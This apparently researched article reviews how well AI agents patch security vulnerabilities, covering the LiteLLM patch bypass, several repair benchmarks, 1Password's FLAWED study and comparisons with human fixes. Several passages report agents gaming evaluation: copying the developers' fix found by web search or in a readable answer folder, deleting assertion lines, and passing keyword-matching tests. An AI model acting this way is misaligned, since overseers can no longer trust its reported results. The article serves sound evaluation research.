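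*Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), describes a fix with several parts. LiteLLM now accepts only commands that start one of seven approved programs. It checks the command when a request arrives and again just before running it, which also catches unsafe settings saved before the update. Only administrators can use the test feature. Dholakia and Jaffer list the flaw as CVE-2026-30623 and Help Net Security uses CVE-2026-42271, but both name the same test feature and the same release, version 1.83.7.

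Researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a vulnerability in LiteLLM, then found that attackers could still exploit it after the update. They got around the patch in less than a second, according to the Swedish trade publication etn.se. That time presumably refers to running the attack, since finding a way past the patch would have taken longer. The project's version history showed that AI had helped write the patch.

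The patch that TrendAI bypassed is probably the one that Dholakia and Jaffer describe, although neither account confirms this. If so, it blocked unapproved programs and kept ordinary users away from the test feature. The account in etn.se does not identify the remaining weakness. Under the fix as described, however, a request can still make LiteLLM start a program on the server. LiteLLM cannot simply remove that ability, because the feature exists to start tools. A full repair would have to control what those programs can do once running, which is harder than checking their names.

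TrendAI attributes the incomplete fix to language models' tendency to choose common, well-documented remedies for a given type of flaw. A list of approved commands is a standard remedy for this one, and it may suit many programs but be inadequate for one whose purpose is to run commands. But a human developer could easily have made the same choice, and the evidence that AI helped write the patch doesn't establish how much a person contributed or checked. The case is good evidence that an AI-assisted patch can reach users incomplete, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens or whether people working alone would do better.

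### When a partial fix is worse than none

Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the proof-of-concept exploit but damages part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. While a flaw is known to be unrepaired, administrators can limit access to the software and watch for attacks. They may stop doing both once they believe a patch has fixed it.

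TrendAI's survey of LiteLLM gives an idea of how many users this can affect. The company found 4,459 installations that anyone could reach over the internet. About 65% were running a version older than the patch. The other 1,560 or so had the patch but were still not fully protected, and their owners had little reason to take further precautions because they had followed the official advice. Attackers had tried to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials from decoy systems that TrendAI had set up.

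Attackers may be able to develop an attack quickly by studying a public patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand studied several security patches for React, a widely used web framework, and had a working attack in half an hour with a language model's help. If a patch is incomplete, such an attack may work even against people who have installed it.

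In the mruby example, the agent's patch removed the crash but left some programs producing wrong answers. This is a different kind of harm, because a crash alerts people to a fault, while users may not notice wrong answers for a long time.

Symptom fixes can also affect later AI models. Le and colleagues point out that AI developers increasingly train models on successful repair attempts. If a repair counts as successful just because the PoC no longer works, a model learns from symptom fixes as though they were good repairs.

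"Strictly worse" is too strong as a general rule. The LiteLLM update appears to have stopped ordinary users from running commands through the test feature, which was an improvement for companies that had given many employees a key. The second PHP patch turns a dangerous memory error into an error message. Partial fixes like these leave people safer as long as everyone knows they are partial.

Some temporary measures don't change the faulty code. Companies that could not update LiteLLM were advised to block the test feature, restrict network access to trusted systems and replace the stored keys. These steps took some work and removed a minor convenience, and blocking the feature cut off the known route to the flaw. A company can also put a filter in front of a program to stop attacks while developers write a proper fix. Akamai's *Bedrohungen durch Frontier‑LLMs* recommends this method, known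 as virtual patching, which Akamai also sells. An administrator who sets up such a filter is unlikely to mistake it for a repair, and can remove it once the real fix arrives.

A temporary fix is easiest to justify when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Users must also be able to manage without whatever it disables, and the maintainers need to keep the report open and assign someone to find the root cause. The second PHP patch would be a sensible stopgap for a website that never mixes numbers and text in `range()`. The agent's mruby patch would be a poor stopgap even for a week, because attackers could reach the same flaw through array assignments and nobody could be sure which results to trust.

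## How often do AI-generated fixes survive strict testing?

The best AI agents now stop the known attack in more than 90% of the cases researchers give them, but far fewer of their patches pass stricter tests. In three studies from autumn 2026, the best agent produced an acceptable fix for 59 to 67% of vulnerabilities on its first attempt. In a fourth study, which used deliberately difficult tasks, the best result was 28%.

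These figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of automatically graded tasks. A score depends on the AI model, but also on which vulnerabilities the researchers chose, how they tested the patches and how much they told the agent.

### The same patches under stricter tests

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues released PatchBench, a set of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code from 32 projects. They gave each of 11 agents the source code, a proof of concept (PoC), the sanitizer's report and the tools to build the program, and turned off web search. Most agents had a budget of $5 per task.

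The table shows, for some of the agents, the share of the 213 tasks each one passed as the researchers added tests, first with related attacks and then by also comparing each fix with a trusted one.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC | Also stops related attacks | Also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
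| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the agents look 1.83 times as successful when graded only by the proof-of-concept (PoC) attack as they do under the full tests. Grading by the PoC alone can also rank them incorrectly. GPT-5 stopped many more of the PoC attacks than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks under the full tests.

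Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later test. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete check near the crash. For example, in the chemistry library RDKit, it enlarged one block of memory just before the program overflowed it, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to different blocks. Some agents removed the feature that crashed. Buttercup, for instance, stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool that analyses network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

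When Shen and colleagues raised Codex's spending limit to $25 per task, the share of tasks it solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and it had stopped improving by $15. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks.

The software around the model mattered more. RoboDuck, built for a US government contest in automated security repair, solved half as many tasks as Codex when both used the same model, partly because RoboDuck ends a run whenever it fails to apply a patch. Each score therefore reflects both the agent and the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the leading models in the table with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and have released even newer ones.

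### Remembered fixes

An agent can pass a benchmark without diagnosing the vulnerabilities if its model's training data included the developers' fixes. Shen and colleagues looked for this in SEC-bench, an older benchmark that contains 300 publicly known vulnerabilities and grades patches by the PoC alone. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks.

To find remembered fixes, the researchers compared the agents' patches with the developers' own. An ordinary text comparison would miss many matches, because an agent can copy the code and change only a comment or an error message. They therefore designed a measure called DiffBLEU, which ignores such details and treats added and deleted lines separately:

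DiffBLEU = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

*T* is the overlap between the words and symbols in the two patches, and *K* is the same overlap with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the code around the changes, and *D* compares how data moves through it. A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as memorised. Three security researchers judged the similarity of 100 pairs of patches by hand to set this threshold. On another 100 pairs, every patch that DiffBLEU flagged was a real match, and only 1.1% of those it did not flag were matches.

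About 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench exceeded the threshold. When the same models saw only the faulty section of code and had no tools, 11% of their patches did. Shen and colleagues suspect that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the old fix. But an agent that sees more of the project may also find the right fix more often, and a missing bounds check may have only one natural repair. DiffBLEU measures how closely a patch resembles the old fix, so it cannot establish whether the model recalled that fix or worked it out.

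For PatchBench, the researchers moved each vulnerability into the newest version of the project that could still contain it, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that an agent that remembered the original patch could no longer apply it. DiffBLEU flagged at most 1.4% of the patches from the three agents they checked. Less memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop, since about 40% of the patches scored zero because the agents had edited entirely different places from the trusted fix.

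PatchBench also makes it harder to pass by patching wherever the program crashed. On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions running when the program crashed. PatchBench includes only vulnerabilities that the developers fixed elsewhere. Shen and colleagues also compared the crash stack with the list of functions running when the program first reached the code the developers later fixed. They kept a vulnerability only if no more than half of all the functions on the two lists combined appeared on both.

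### Are newer models closing the gap?

The Northwestern University study by Le and colleagues compared three Claude models on 112 past bugs, using the same agent software. The bugs come from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and each bug has a developer's test that the agent never saw. The researchers told the agent how to build and test each project but did not give it the proof of concept (PoC).

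| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the developer's test | Gap | PoC-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 33.9 points | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 36.6 points | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 29.5 points | 32.7% |

Over the whole series of models, the pass rate on developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and the rate on PoCs by 12.5. The gap between the two rates widened slightly and then narrowed. Newer models therefore seem to be getting better at real repair as well as at stopping crashes. Le and colleagues write that the rate on developers' tests improved much more slowly than the rate on PoCs, which is true of the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 but not of the whole series.

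The evidence for this trend is thin, because the researchers ran each model only once and the narrowing depends on a few bugs. Opus is also Anthropic's larger line of models, so the last step reflects greater size as well as a newer generation. Anthropic has since released successors to all three models.

The projects' existing regression tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. All three models' patches passed these tests for about 95 to 97% of the bugs.

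In March 2026, Yu and colleagues found a similar gap. They ran three repair tools on 209 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, using each tool with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from spring 2025 and have had several successors. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the regression tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' tests. That is close to the 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the later study, but the results are not fully independent because two researchers worked on both studies.

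The outcome depended heavily on the vulnerability. Yu and colleagues tried to patch each one 30 times. For 31% of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the developer's test. For another 28%, some patches passed the basic tests but none passed the developer's test. In those cases, a maintainer who asked for another patch would probably get another wrong one that looked right.

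The researchers also examined why the 1,250 patches failed:

- About 54% broke documented behaviour, like the PHP patch that rejected legitimate calls.
- About 41% changed a different function from the one the developers fixed. In one Python bug, a missing value caused a crash. The tool checked for the missing value at the crash, while the developers stopped the program from creating the invalid object in the first place.
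- The remaining 4% or so used poor coding practice. One patch for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, added two numbers and then checked whether the sum had become too large. C++ lets a compiler assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so the compiler may delete the check.

### How the set-up changes the score

Agents do better when researchers tell them how to build and test the software. Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the same bugs with and without these instructions. The instructions raised its PoC pass rate on C and C++ bugs from 72% to 92%. They made little difference for Go and Rust, whose projects mostly use standard build commands that an agent can work out. Across all languages, the pass rate on developers' tests rose only from 41.1% to 43.8%.

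Giving the agent a PoC helped when the agent could read it. For Go bugs, the PoC was a short program that showed which function failed and how to call it. With this program, the agent stopped 95.2% of the attacks, up from 69.4% without it, and passed 48.4% of the developers' tests, up from 41.9%. For C and C++ bugs, the PoC was usually a file of raw data, and neither rate changed.

A model does much worse when it cannot test its work. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) gave a Google model vulnerable Java code and the name of the weakness, and asked it for corrected code. The model had no tools and could not compile or run anything. (The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another. Google has since released newer models than both.) It produced 319 usable patches for 64 vulnerabilities from the Vul4J collection, and only 24.8% of the patches were fully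 correct.

Another 51.4% failed both the security test and the project's own tests. Al-Maamari attributes these failures to a wrong repair strategy, meaning that the model wrote valid Java but misunderstood what needed to change. The programs may still have mostly worked, since three quarters of all the patches passed about 97% or more of the project's tests. A further 10.3% passed all of those tests but left the software open to attack. Results also varied by type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of the infinite loops it attempted, but none of its 40 patches for faulty input checks worked. These results are a reason to be cautious about pasting code into a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about agents that can run tests and revise their patches.

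Leaked answers can raise a score further. Le and colleagues describe three cases involving Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- With web search on, the agent found the developers' fix for a bug in a Go package within its first four actions after reading the bug description. It later cited the page it had copied from.
- In another task, the project's full history was available. The bug report mentioned an earlier, similar bug, so the agent looked up the earlier fix and followed it almost line for line. A human developer might well do the same.
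- In an early version of the test system, the agent could read the folder that held the correct patch. Its changes were identical to that patch.

The researchers closed these routes for their main experiments. They also surveyed five benchmarks that others use to test AI repair agents and found that each left open at least one known source of error.

Other testing faults make agents look worse than they are. Claude Code silently called a second model before each command, but the test system couldn't connect to that model, so each command started about two minutes late. The delays affected large projects most because they need many commands, and an outsider reading the results would have blamed the model for running out of time.

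### Results from the newest models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) includes three newer models. The researchers planted new flaws in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The agents had no internet access and were not told what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected. A patch had to block the researchers' attacks and pass tests of the software's normal functions.

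Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of first attempts, Gemini 4 Argon on 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6% at an average of four cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, because the flaws were new and the published fix for each project's original vulnerability failed the tests.

With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once. It succeeded every time on 132 tasks and only sometimes on another 66. But a maintainer with four patches and no hidden tests would have to work out which one was right.

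These CWE-bench scores are higher than PatchBench's, even though the agents had to find the flaws as well as fix them. That suggests progress, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and tests. PatchBench's comparison of outputs lowered its scores by an average of 8.1 points, and CWE-bench does not appear to make such a comparison.

CWE-bench also covers flaws that crash-based benchmarks leave out. The agents did worst on flaws in logins and in how software decides which requests to trust, and no single agent fixed more than about 60% of these. A program with a faulty login check usually keeps running normally, so the agent has no crash to investigate.

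Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* also reports steady improvement since 2025, based on manual checks of patches for 63 vulnerabilities from the same US government contest. The starting point was Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which correctly fixed 33 of them.

### Do the tests reject good patches?

A developer's test can require one particular design when others would be just as safe. For example, after fixing a crash in Python, the developers wrote a test that requires the program to report a "TypeError" when it receives certain bad input. A patch that rejected the input with a different error would fail this test, which the agent could not see. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality.

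The tests also let bad patches through, so the figure is not a strict lower bound. Yu and colleagues judged that 10.1% of the 1,702 patches that passed had evaded a check instead of fixing the problem. Some had deleted the line that stops the program when something that should be impossible happens. PatchBench's tests are stricter, but about 7% of the Codex patches that passed them still left part of the root cause in place.

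Faulty grading can also reject correct patches. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a blog post about 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, carries a correction because five of its tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points, but the best model, GPT-5.5, still solved only half of the tasks. In one full run of the Northwestern benchmark, the agent's tests conflicted with the developers' tests in about 32% of the cases. The researchers now restore the original test files before grading.

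Other tests are too easy to pass. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), many tests in the CVE-Factory collection search the source code for certain words instead of running the program. An agent could pass some of them by adding a comment.

Unfair tests probably do not account for most of the gap on PatchBench. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. It is less clear whether developers' tests reject sound patches. Yu and colleagues compared the rejected patches with the developers' solution and attributed a patch's failure to a misunderstanding of the root cause if it changed a different function. That group could include some sound repairs that failed the test for another reason.

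### Are the tasks typical?

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench, 59.2% on PatchBench and 26.1% on SecProbe. The tests, agent software and task difficulty differed across the three benchmarks.

For *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 353 programs with several flaws in each. Their system used earlier results to choose tasks that would best separate strong agents from weak ones, so tasks that every agent could solve were of little use. An agent passed a task only if it found and fixed every flaw without breaking the program. The highest pass rate was 28.33%, from the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Many of the failures were partial repairs. The programs scored 44.5 out of 100 on average before the agents started, and the best agent raised that to about 76.

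PatchBench leaves out the vulnerabilities that are easiest to locate. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash stack in only 92 of 300 cases. If that share is typical of memory errors, PatchBench's failure rate applies to the harder third of them.

Some selection criteria make the tasks easier than ordinary maintenance work. Le and colleagues included only projects that they could build and test in under half an hour and whose developers had written a test for the fix. These requirements probably favour well-run projects. The Python benchmark excluded fixes that required major changes to how other programs use the code.

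None of these studies randomly sampled the vulnerabilities that maintainers receive, so their failure rates don't apply to AI-generated fixes in general. But on PatchBench and in the Northwestern study, between a third and two fifths of the best agents' patches that stopped the known attack failed a stricter test.

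## How much depends on the diagnosis, and do people do better?

Many of the patches that fail strict tests change different code than the developers' fix did, which suggests the agent misjudged the cause. If that is the main problem, agents should do much better when a person gives them the right diagnosis. Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password tested this by giving the same model the same vulnerability with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. They called the study FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

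### The FLAWED study

1Password published the study on August 6, 2026 and updated it on October 26. The researchers chose six vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was Copy Fail, and another was a use-after-free flaw in Chrome for macOS, in which the program kept using memory after releasing it. The other four let attackers run their own code on someone else's machine. They affected the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, which developers use to add AI features to Java programs. All six had become public so recently that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. They were also hard to repair, because each complete fix required changes to several files, functions or code paths, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

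The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in three set-ups. The model either wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch after seeing the results of automated checks, or explored the code freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers also used nine prompt templates, which imitated how different developers write and varied in how complete and correct their information was. They ran each combination 20 times, producing 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have searched for the published fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080 patches into five classes.

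| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removes the vulnerability and leaves other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Removes the vulnerability but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the vulnerability in place | 49.3% |
| Removes the vulnerability but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the vulnerability in place and adds a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% failure rate that news reports quoted (the small difference is rounding). The researchers had expected clean fixes (the top row) more than 67% of the time.

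The patches in the second row stopped the attack, but some also rejected valid input, and others subtly changed how the program read expressions. Some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which is weaker because it blocks only the bad values someone thought to include.

### Escaped characters in Spring AI

The Spring AI patches show how the choice of diagnosis shapes a fix. Spring AI passed text from users to an evaluator for the Spring Expression Language, a small language for expressions that Java programs evaluate at runtime. The evaluator could do far more than the feature needed, so an attacker could send it text that made the server run commands.

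Both models often escaped selected characters in the user's text, marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. This can block the malicious string in the proof of concept, but the evaluator remains as powerful as before, and a different string might still reach it. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so an attacker's input can do much less harm.

Someone who thinks the problem is dangerous characters in the input will naturally write the first patch, while someone who thinks the evaluator has too much power will write the second. Both diagnoses fit the attack, but only the second also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

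1Password calls patches like the first one fragile, and it found them even among the patches in the top two rows of the table. A patch counted as a complete fix if it closed all the *known* routes to the flaw, so a complete fix could still leave the dangerous evaluator in place. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that about 37.5% of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile.

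*Off-by-1 Labs*, the page of 1Password's research unit, says that only 17% of the AI-generated patches were robust fixes. Keith Hoodlet, who headed the unit, told Underhill that the figure was 17% of only the clean fixes. The page is probably right, because 26.0% of the patches were clean, and removing 37.5% of those leaves about 16% of all patches.

### Right, wrong and missing guidance

Published figures for the effect of guidance differ, apparently because they define success differently. In August, news reports put models' success rate at 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The company's current page gives 31% and 15%. Underhill's "fix-success" figures seem to include patches that removed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour, while the current page counts only clean fixes. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*,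 gives two more clean-fix rates, so the two measures can be compared.

| Guidance in the prompt | Vulnerability removed | Vulnerability removed and other behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

In every row, slightly under half of the fixes are clean, which supports this reading. The 15% on the company's page doesn't match the table, which has 7.4%. The page may count a wider range of bad prompts, since it refers to wrong information about either the root cause or the fix. Or it may have paired the new clean-fix rate for correct guidance with the old figure for wrong guidance. With either figure, wrong guidance made the results much worse.

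Correct guidance raised the share of patches that removed the vulnerability by about 15 percentage points over no guidance, while wrong guidance lowered it by 35 points. A wrong diagnosis therefore had more than twice the effect of a correct one. Even with information that the researchers had carefully vetted, more than two thirds of the patches had some defect.

Wrong guidance hurt so much partly because the models tended to follow it. HeadTopics describes cases where a model's own tools returned information that contradicted the prompt, and the model followed the prompt anyway. Mierczuk and colleagues think a developer who received a mistaken bug report would have a good chance of noticing the contradiction and going back to the person who wrote it, but they did not test any developers.

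The models also had what the researchers call tunnel vision. They closed the route the proof of concept took but overlooked a neighbouring route to the same flaw, or fixed the code in front of them but missed related code in another file. Correct guidance would help with this only if it listed all the routes. Underhill reports that more detail generally helped. The most detailed prompts raised the rate of successful fixes from 51.8% to 76.3%, though they did little to stop models from adding new vulnerabilities.

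### Problems with the grading

A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points to admissions in the paper that the headline figures don't reflect. Claude and ChatGPT graded the patches, including their own. When the researchers reviewed patches themselves, they agreed with the automated grades only 65.9% of the time.

The answer key was also wrong for Copy Fail. The researchers told the grading models to treat the maintainers' published fix as correct. That fix undid the 2017 optimisation, but it contained an off-by-one error (the code counted one too many or one too few). The maintainers corrected the error in their next change. The key left out that correction, so a model that made the same mistake could get full marks.

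Of the Copy Fail patches, 129 of ChatGPT's 400 and 119 of Claude's 383 contained the off-by-one error. The graders noticed it in 24 of these 248 patches. If the other 224 all count as new vulnerabilities, then across the whole study the share of patches that added a vulnerability rises from 4.5% to about 8%, and the share of clean fixes could fall from 26% to about 22%.

The graders also had trouble with the Chrome flaw. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the misuse of memory into a callback, a function that the program runs later, instead of removing it. Many of these patches passed as clean fixes.

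Both errors made the models look better than they were, so correcting them weakens the case that AI patches are sound. The effect of the other mismatches is harder to judge. Some may only concern whether a patch that removed the vulnerability also changed the program's behaviour, which would affect the clean-fix rate but not the number of vulnerabilities removed.

Other criticism points in the opposite direction. Wheeler summarises a review that Trail of Bits published in September, which objected that the researchers had told the agent in some prompts to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests. They had also left both models on their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. According to the review, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack that the agent had received. Trail of Bits has a stake in the question because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI's money.

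The 86% covers only the known attack, so it doesn't measure complete repair. The complaint about wrong instructions is a fair criticism of the average, because a study with more misleading prompts would report a lower one. But wrong instructions don't explain the low clean-fix rate, which was only 31% even with correct guidance. The default settings and the ban on testing are more serious objections, and 1Password now acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

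The paper's presentation also drew complaints. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the paper's "peer review" was a reading by three people from the industry, and that the paper overlooked earlier academic work on the same question. The revised title specifies complex, novel vulnerabilities, a limit that much of the press coverage had left out. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the researchers did not test the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

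The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI patches work. It averages results across six difficult vulnerabilities and a deliberately mixed set of prompts, and the graders were unreliable.

The count of 248 faulty Copy Fail patches is much more reliable. It came from comparing each rewritten function with the corrected kernel code, without an AI grader. Anyone can repeat the comparison because 1Password released the patches. The observation about tunnel vision is also reliable because it comes from reading the patches.

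The effect of guidance is probably also real, though its measured size is unreliable. flyingpenguin accepts that a fifty-point swing is too large to be produced solely by a grader that is wrong a third of the time. Random errors would tend to shrink the gap. But a grader that compares every patch with the official fix could widen it by failing sound patches that look different because the prompt steered the model toward another fix. That might explain some of the fifty points, but probably not most of them.

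### How good are human fixes?

The study has no human baseline, because nobody gave a group of developers the same six vulnerabilities with the same misleading prompts. flyingpenguin notes that the paper mentions two fixes by people, both defective. One is the Copy Fail fix, which had an off-by-one error. The other is from freenginx, a web server whose maintainers wrote their own fix instead of using one from Trail of Bits. Their fix let any client crash the server. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that maintainers' first fixes can be wrong.

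In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected a much larger set of public vulnerabilities, 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches. These were published up to May 2025, mostly before coding agents were common. The researchers found 1,646 CVEs that linked to more than one patch and read all of them to learn why. The reason was often harmless, such as repairing several versions of the same program. But in 641 cases an earlier patch had been incomplete, and in 119 an earlier patch had introduced a new bug.

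One of the incomplete patches was for a flaw in XFS, a file system in the Linux kernel. XFS read a count from the disk, and a very large count could cause an overflow. The developers added a check that rejected any count above a maximum. However, they had stored the count as a signed number, so a huge value could be read as a negative one, which was below the maximum and passed the check. A second patch made the count unsigned 18 days later.

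This looks a lot like the fragile patches that AI models write. Qi and colleagues also describe a human version of tunnel vision, in which a report shows one way to attack the software, the developers block that one, and later analysis reveals others. They mention pressure to respond quickly as one factor behind repeated patches.

The 641 incomplete fixes are about 2.6% of all the CVEs in the collection. This figure and 1Password's 53.9% measure different things, so they don't show that people are twenty times as reliable. The 2.6% includes only failures that somebody discovered and recorded under the same CVE number. It covers easy vulnerabilities as well as hard ones, and patches that had already been through a project's own review. 1Password looked for defects in raw attempts at six hard problems.

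### Direct comparisons

Two studies do compare AI and human changes under similar conditions, though both look mainly at ordinary programming work rather than at security fixes.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) measured how often patches introduce *new* vulnerabilities, using SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects and the changes that resolved them. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote patches for about 21,000 reports and introduced 135 vulnerabilities. The developers' patches for the same reports introduced 12. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and more recent OpenAI model, attempted only the 2,294 reports in the test set and introduced 3 vulnerabilities, compared with 2 for the developers.

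The researchers ran three scanning tools on the files before and after each patch, and kept a file only if at least two tools reported something new in it. One researcher then checked each report by hand. This method misses flaws that the scanners cannot recognise, whoever wrote them, so all the counts are probably too low.

The 11 to 1 ratio is for Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that worked without tools. It also compares the model's unreviewed patches with the final versions of developers' patches, which projects had merged after any review. A maintainer's review might have stopped some of the 135 vulnerabilities. The result for GPT-5.4 nano is too small to show a difference in either direction, since a gap of one vulnerability in more than two thousand patches could easily be chance.

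Even agents can introduce many vulnerabilities. OpenHands, running a Claude model from October 2024, introduced 44 on the test set, although 35 of them came from its patches for just three problem reports. A few bad patches can therefore account for most of the total.

Sajadi and colleagues gave Llama part of the diagnosis by supplying the exact files that the developers had changed, which showed roughly where the repair belonged. It still introduced far more vulnerabilities. Most of them came in response to bug reports that lacked a code example, a description of the correct behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. The location of a repair evidently doesn't show what the repair should achieve.

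Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, avoid the problem of review by looking only at changes that projects had already merged. They followed pull requests from five coding agents and from people in popular GitHub projects during the first half of 2025, and counted how many needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. They used an AI judge to decide whether a later change repaired the earlier one, and tested it against human readers. About 90% of the follow-up fixes it identified were genuine.

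The agents' changes needed such a fix 3.68% of the time, compared with 2.34% for people's changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the gap is modest and could be quite small. The study predates the current agents by more than a year.

Agents opened about 70% of the pull requests that repaired agents' work, and people opened 27%. These figures don't show who noticed the faults, because a fix would count as the agent's even if a person spotted the fault and asked the agent to correct it.

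| What researchers counted | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities in about 21,000 SWE-bench patches (Llama 3.3) | 135 | 12 |
| New vulnerabilities in SWE-bench's test set (GPT-5.4 nano) | 3 | 2 |
| Merged changes that needed a follow-up fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Public vulnerabilities with a recorded incomplete patch | Not measured separately | 2.6% |
| Failed patches for six complex vulnerabilities | 53.9% | Not measured |

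People seem to have had an advantage in 2025, at least on everyday changes. It is unknown whether experienced maintainers beat current agents on a complex vulnerability when both have the same information and face the same strict tests. The bottom row lacks that comparison, which would settle whether people do better.

### Does the diagnosis have to come from a person?

The guidance figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a human diagnosis must be to help. Suppose a maintainer tells the agent the root cause and is right with probability *p*. If the agent follows the advice, as the models in the study tended to, it removes the vulnerability with probability 0.65*p* + 0.152(1 − *p*), compared with 0.504 without advice. The advice therefore helps on average only if *p* is above about 0.71, or 0.73 using the clean-fix rates.

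These thresholds are only illustrative, because they depend on figures from unreliable graders and on the particular wrong answers the researchers wrote. But they show that a person who is right two times out of three could make the agent's work worse. A maintainer who knows the code well may easily exceed the thresholds, but someone who forwards a guess from a bug report may not. 1Password advises developers not to give a model guidance they are unsure of.

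The figures also show that a model can often find a workable diagnosis without a person's help. With no guidance, the two models removed about half of these vulnerabilities, even though the researchers had picked only hard ones.

Automated systems can also sometimes discover that a diagnosis was too narrow. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that keeps attacking its own patches. After a patch blocks the original attack, the system searches for another attack that exploits the same vulnerability and runs it to confirm that it works. It found one in 41% of runs. A maintainer who sees that second attack learns that the patch treated a symptom, without first having to work out the root cause.

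Such a search would miss the one-fifth of patches in 1Password's study that removed the vulnerability but broke something else. Catching those patches requires knowing what the software is supposed to do. An AI model can read some of that in tests and documentation, but only maintainers and users know the rest.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude from this, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. Each attempt costs $2.11 to $2.81, and 26% of attempts produce a clean fix, so a good patch costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. But it comes with about three bad ones, and an expert has to tell them apart.

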